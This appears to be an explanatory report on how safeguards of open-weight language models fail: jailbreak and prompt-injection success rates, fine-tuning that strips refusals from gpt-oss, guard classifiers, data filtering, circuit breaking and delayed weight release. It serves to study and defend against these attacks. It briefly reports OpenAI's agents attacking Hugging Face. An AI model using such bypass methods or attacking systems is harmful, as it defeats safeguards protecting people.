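A third-party host without a guard may try to enforce its rules through instructions in the system message. gpt-oss-120b followed such instructions less reliably than o4-mini, a model of similar ability that OpenAI hosts itself. When a user's message tried to override the system message, gpt-oss-120b kept following the system message 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI warns that developers who build on gpt-oss may be less able to prevent jailbreaks this way than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

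Sending the same prompts to the same model in two of these settings would best show what the developer's guard adds. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close to this test with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The audit compared Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, with a third party's copy of the official weights, which had none. But the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service and not on the third party's, so the reasoning, the filter or both could explain any difference in refusals.

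### How well current open-weight models refuse

Most published tests of open-weight models measure the developer's trained-in refusals, with the weights unchanged. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, includes one such test on tasks for AI agents. In some tasks the user directly asks for something malicious, and in others the malicious instruction is in material the agent reads while working.

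| Model | Fully refused direct requests (194 tasks) | Gave no actionable help on direct requests | Fully refused indirect instructions (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 77.3% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 65.5% | 15.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 66.0% | 2.5% |

Even the most cautious of these models at least partly complied with more than a quarter of the direct requests. GLM-5.2 refused one of 57 harmless tasks and the others refused none, which suggests that their developers have some room for stricter refusal training.

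Models can look much safer when tested with direct requests outside such agent tasks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 100% of direct harmful requests, but that attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack. In Karne's tests, Gemma 4 answered over half of the requests without any attack when they were worded indirectly.

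The DeepSeek result applies to the developer-hosted setting, because Struppek and colleagues used the company's own service. Any guard DeepSeek may have run there didn't stop the attacks. Hosting a model lets its developer add a second layer but doesn't guarantee that the layer works. The attacks left nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ability in biology, chemistry and coding intact, whereas two of the attacks on Claude's classifiers sharply reduced Claude's accuracy. One of the weaknesses was already publicly known from the previous DeepSeek model. DeepSeek can still fix it on its own service, but not in copies that people have downloaded.

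Comparisons between open and closed models can easily mix models tested alone with models tested behind external classifiers. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so no external DeepSeek safeguard could affect the results. The US group included the open-weight gpt-oss, but also GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which outsiders normally reach only through their developers' services. Classifiers may therefore have blocked some of the 92% of requests that the US models didn't comply with.

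A model's refusals can also be strong in one subject and missing in another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that a British and an American government institute ran shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the development of software exploits or offensive cyber operations. Removing the model's refusals would therefore change little for such requests.

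None of these tests altered the weights, so their refusal rates don't apply to the fourth setting, where users modify the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually judge an open-weight release by how often the released version refuses, although a determined attacker will modify it. They made modified versions of a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published the model, and measured what these versions could do. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, has good data and strong training software, and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but can't build such a model from scratch.

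An additional training stage brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering the model's score on a general science test. The team then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity and compared them with open models from other developers and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

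Removing the refusals mattered most on long questions about biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the modified model scored above the experts' score of 20%. Anyone who had seen only the first score could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

The modified model scored below the expert score of 54% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model.

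Modifying gpt-oss made little difference to its cybersecurity performance. The original model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI concluded that even the modified model stayed below High in both fields, and that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could do in biology. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI tested the model as if an attacker had removed the trained-in layer, so this case for release depends on what the model cannot do rather than on that layer.

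Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with unmodified versions of other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overstated what gpt-oss adds. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, since their training data was fairly small and the tools they gave the model were basic.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published the test results at which a model would count as High. Outsiders can therefore see the modified model's scores but can't tell how close they came to that threshold.

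The result will also soon be out of date. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. Each new release needs its own test, and the conclusion for gpt-oss-120b can't be extended to Kimi K3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

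### Guard models that a user can leave out

Some developers publish guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, as well as chat models. A business or third-party host can use these to add something close to a large developer's second layer.

But they are separate downloads, and the chat model works just as well without them. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, lists the same guard on its page *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* as a model customers can deploy on dedicated processors. Somebody has to choose the guard, pay for it and connect it to the chat model. It has 117 billion parameters, as many as the larger gpt-oss model, so a user who runs both needs roughly twice the memory. OpenAI also offers a version with about 20 billion parameters, which needs less memory.

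An optional guard helps when the person running the system wants to control what other people do with it, as a company offering a public chatbot may well want to. A person who wants harmful answers from a private copy has no reason to install a guard, and if one came built in, they could rewrite the guard's policy or retrain it.

Installing a safety classifier doesn't restore all the protection that was lost. In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed many of the softly worded requests that Gemma 4 answered. The narrow classifiers that companies train for their own services have done much better on the subjects they cover, but users can't install them without the developer's permission.

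### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal once its refusals are gone. A filtered model may still answer a harmful request, so its leak rate may not fall, but the answer should be less useful.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They first searched all the training documents for a list of terms linked to biological threats. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. The weaker filter was more selective in the final stage, using a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1%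 as much computing as training.

The team measured each model's knowledge with questions about biology related to biological weapons, and removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't drop noticeably.

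The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within several hundred steps. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which is far more than a casual attempt would involve but far below the million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study, so the test doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could restore.

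A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone provides. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones used it about as readily as the unfiltered ones. This matters for agents that can search the web, although the team notes that the model may add little there, since a person with the same search tool could find the passage too. A company that hosts its model could even benefit from this weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and connecting it only for users it trusts.

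Milder filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI reused older filters for gpt-oss, which cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. o4-mini was trained without that reduction, but when Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, they performed about equally well in biology. Perhaps a model can learn most of a subject's facts from half of the documents, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove nearly all of them.

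Filtering also seems harder when a dangerous skill has many harmless uses. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, and still did better than its predecessor. No outside group had verified the figures when Moonshot announced them. A good programmer can work out much of what a hacker needs to know, so removing hacking material while keeping the coding skills may have limited effect.

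### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make a safeguard harder to remove. Circuit breaking, the most tamper-resistant method in an earlier comparison, trains the model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal activations. The model then handles such material badly instead of declining to discuss it.

In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as data filtering before any tampering, but it was much less durable. Further training on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. A user could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting the model to an ordinary task.

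Another method, training the model against simulated tampering, has done no better so far. O'Brien and colleagues left it out because it takes a lot of computing and is hard to get right. Other researchers had also found that it resisted further training poorly and damaged the model's general abilities.

The two kinds of safeguard complement each other. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous passages that came with the question, which filtering could not do. Models with both safeguards resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one. But all of these models failed when the attacker both retrained them and supplied the dangerous information.

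A hosted guard lies out of the attacker's reach, whereas a user who downloads the weights can change every safeguard inside them.

The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge tests. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

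### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. In those eleven days, users could reach the model only through services that could still change or withdraw it, and the British and American institutes carried out their assessment.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a similar schedule, launching on October 24 with its weights due by November 4. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were out. Testers can attack the hosted model during the delay, but they can't measure how much hacking ability further training would restore. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine published their results on November 9, five days after the planned release date. A delay therefore protects most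 if the developer lets outside testers modify the weights before release, as OpenAI's own staff did with gpt-oss, and is willing to cancel the release if the results are bad.

Keeping the weights private preserves both layers as long as they aren't stolen. It also deprives people of the benefits of open models and doesn't affect models that other developers publish.

### The dispute over open release

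Supporters of open models point to uses that hosted models serve badly. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can study the model directly. OpenAI expects particular benefits for health care where privacy and cost are obstacles, and gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on the company's health tests. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models prevent control of the technology from concentrating in a few companies.

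Safety research also depends on open models. Karne's and Zhao's measurements of activations and the attack experiments on Vicuna required downloadable weights. Without them, outsiders would know very little about how refusals and guards fail together.

Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Users can retrain an open model to refuse more, and OpenAI suggests this to developers who run into new jailbreaks.

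The other main argument for release is that one more open model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss and supported it with test results. The Semafor column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* goes further, arguing that governments should prepare for powerful models without safeguards instead of trying to prevent them. It accepts that users can strip an open model of its safeguards, but holds that Chinese open models can't do much damage yet and that nobody could enforce a ban.

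Opponents answer that a release is permanent, while a judgement that the risk is small holds only for the day it is made. Comparing each model with the best existing one also allows the total risk to grow without limit. If every new model scores two points above the last, each adds little, but ten add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

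The argument that open models aren't yet dangerous is also weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. In the joint government assessment, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result overstates the danger to well-protected companies.

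How long a dangerous ability is available only in guarded models depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The British institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American institute's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind overall. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts Kimi K3 at least four months behind and most likely six. These estimates cover different models and abilities, but all are less than a year. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced cyber abilities may spread "without the same safeguards".

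A classifier on a closed model still limits access to abilities that open models lack, even if it does so for only a few months for any one ability. In tests, the leading US models with their system-level safeguards switched off gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Some people want closed developers to remove their classifiers because open models will soon offer the same abilities. thezvi mocks this as releasing a bigger genie because a smaller one is already out of the bottle, and the test results support him for now.

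Both sides could accept releasing a model if its modified version is clearly too weak to cause severe harm. OpenAI tried to apply this standard to gpt-oss. They would still disagree about borderline models. Supporters would compare such a model with what people can already download, while opponents would worry that the assessment could be wrong and nobody could take the model back.

### Hosted fine-tuning keeps the guard and may lose the refusals

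Many people want open weights mainly to adapt a model to their own work. Hosted fine-tuning partly meets this need. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains and runs the adapted model without handing over the weights. As with a downloaded model, the extra training may weaken the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened even with harmless training data. But the provider's guard still checks every request.

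In the example with 60 leaks, suppose a customer's fine-tuning removes all refusals. The model now answers all 1,000 harmful requests, and the guard still misses 200, so leaks rise from 60 to 200. Without the guard there would be 1,000, so the same guard is far more valuable than it was before the fine-tuning.

The guard's recall on answered requests also rises, from 40% to 80%, because the model now answers the easy requests that the guard is good at catching. A provider that tracked only recall would see an apparent improvement while the number of leaks more than tripled. Fine-tuning providers should therefore track the leak rate and test each adapted model on a fixed set of harmful requests before deploying it.

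A text guard works as well as before after the model is fine-tuned, but Duan found that fine-tuning can make an activation probe less accurate. A provider that relies on a probe should refit it for each adapted model, or at least check that it is still accurate.

A customer may also deliberately misuse the service. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research on harmful fine-tuning that is hard for a provider to notice, so checking the customer's examples isn't enough. Unlike the publisher of an open model, the provider can monitor how people use the adapted model, improve the guard when it finds that harmful content got past it, and close the account.

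These advantages depend on the customer being unable to get the model elsewhere. If its weights are public, someone the provider's guard keeps blocking can download them and fine-tune the model without the guard. For open-weight models, a guard on hosted fine-tuning mainly protects against accidents and against people without the equipment or skill to run the model themselves.
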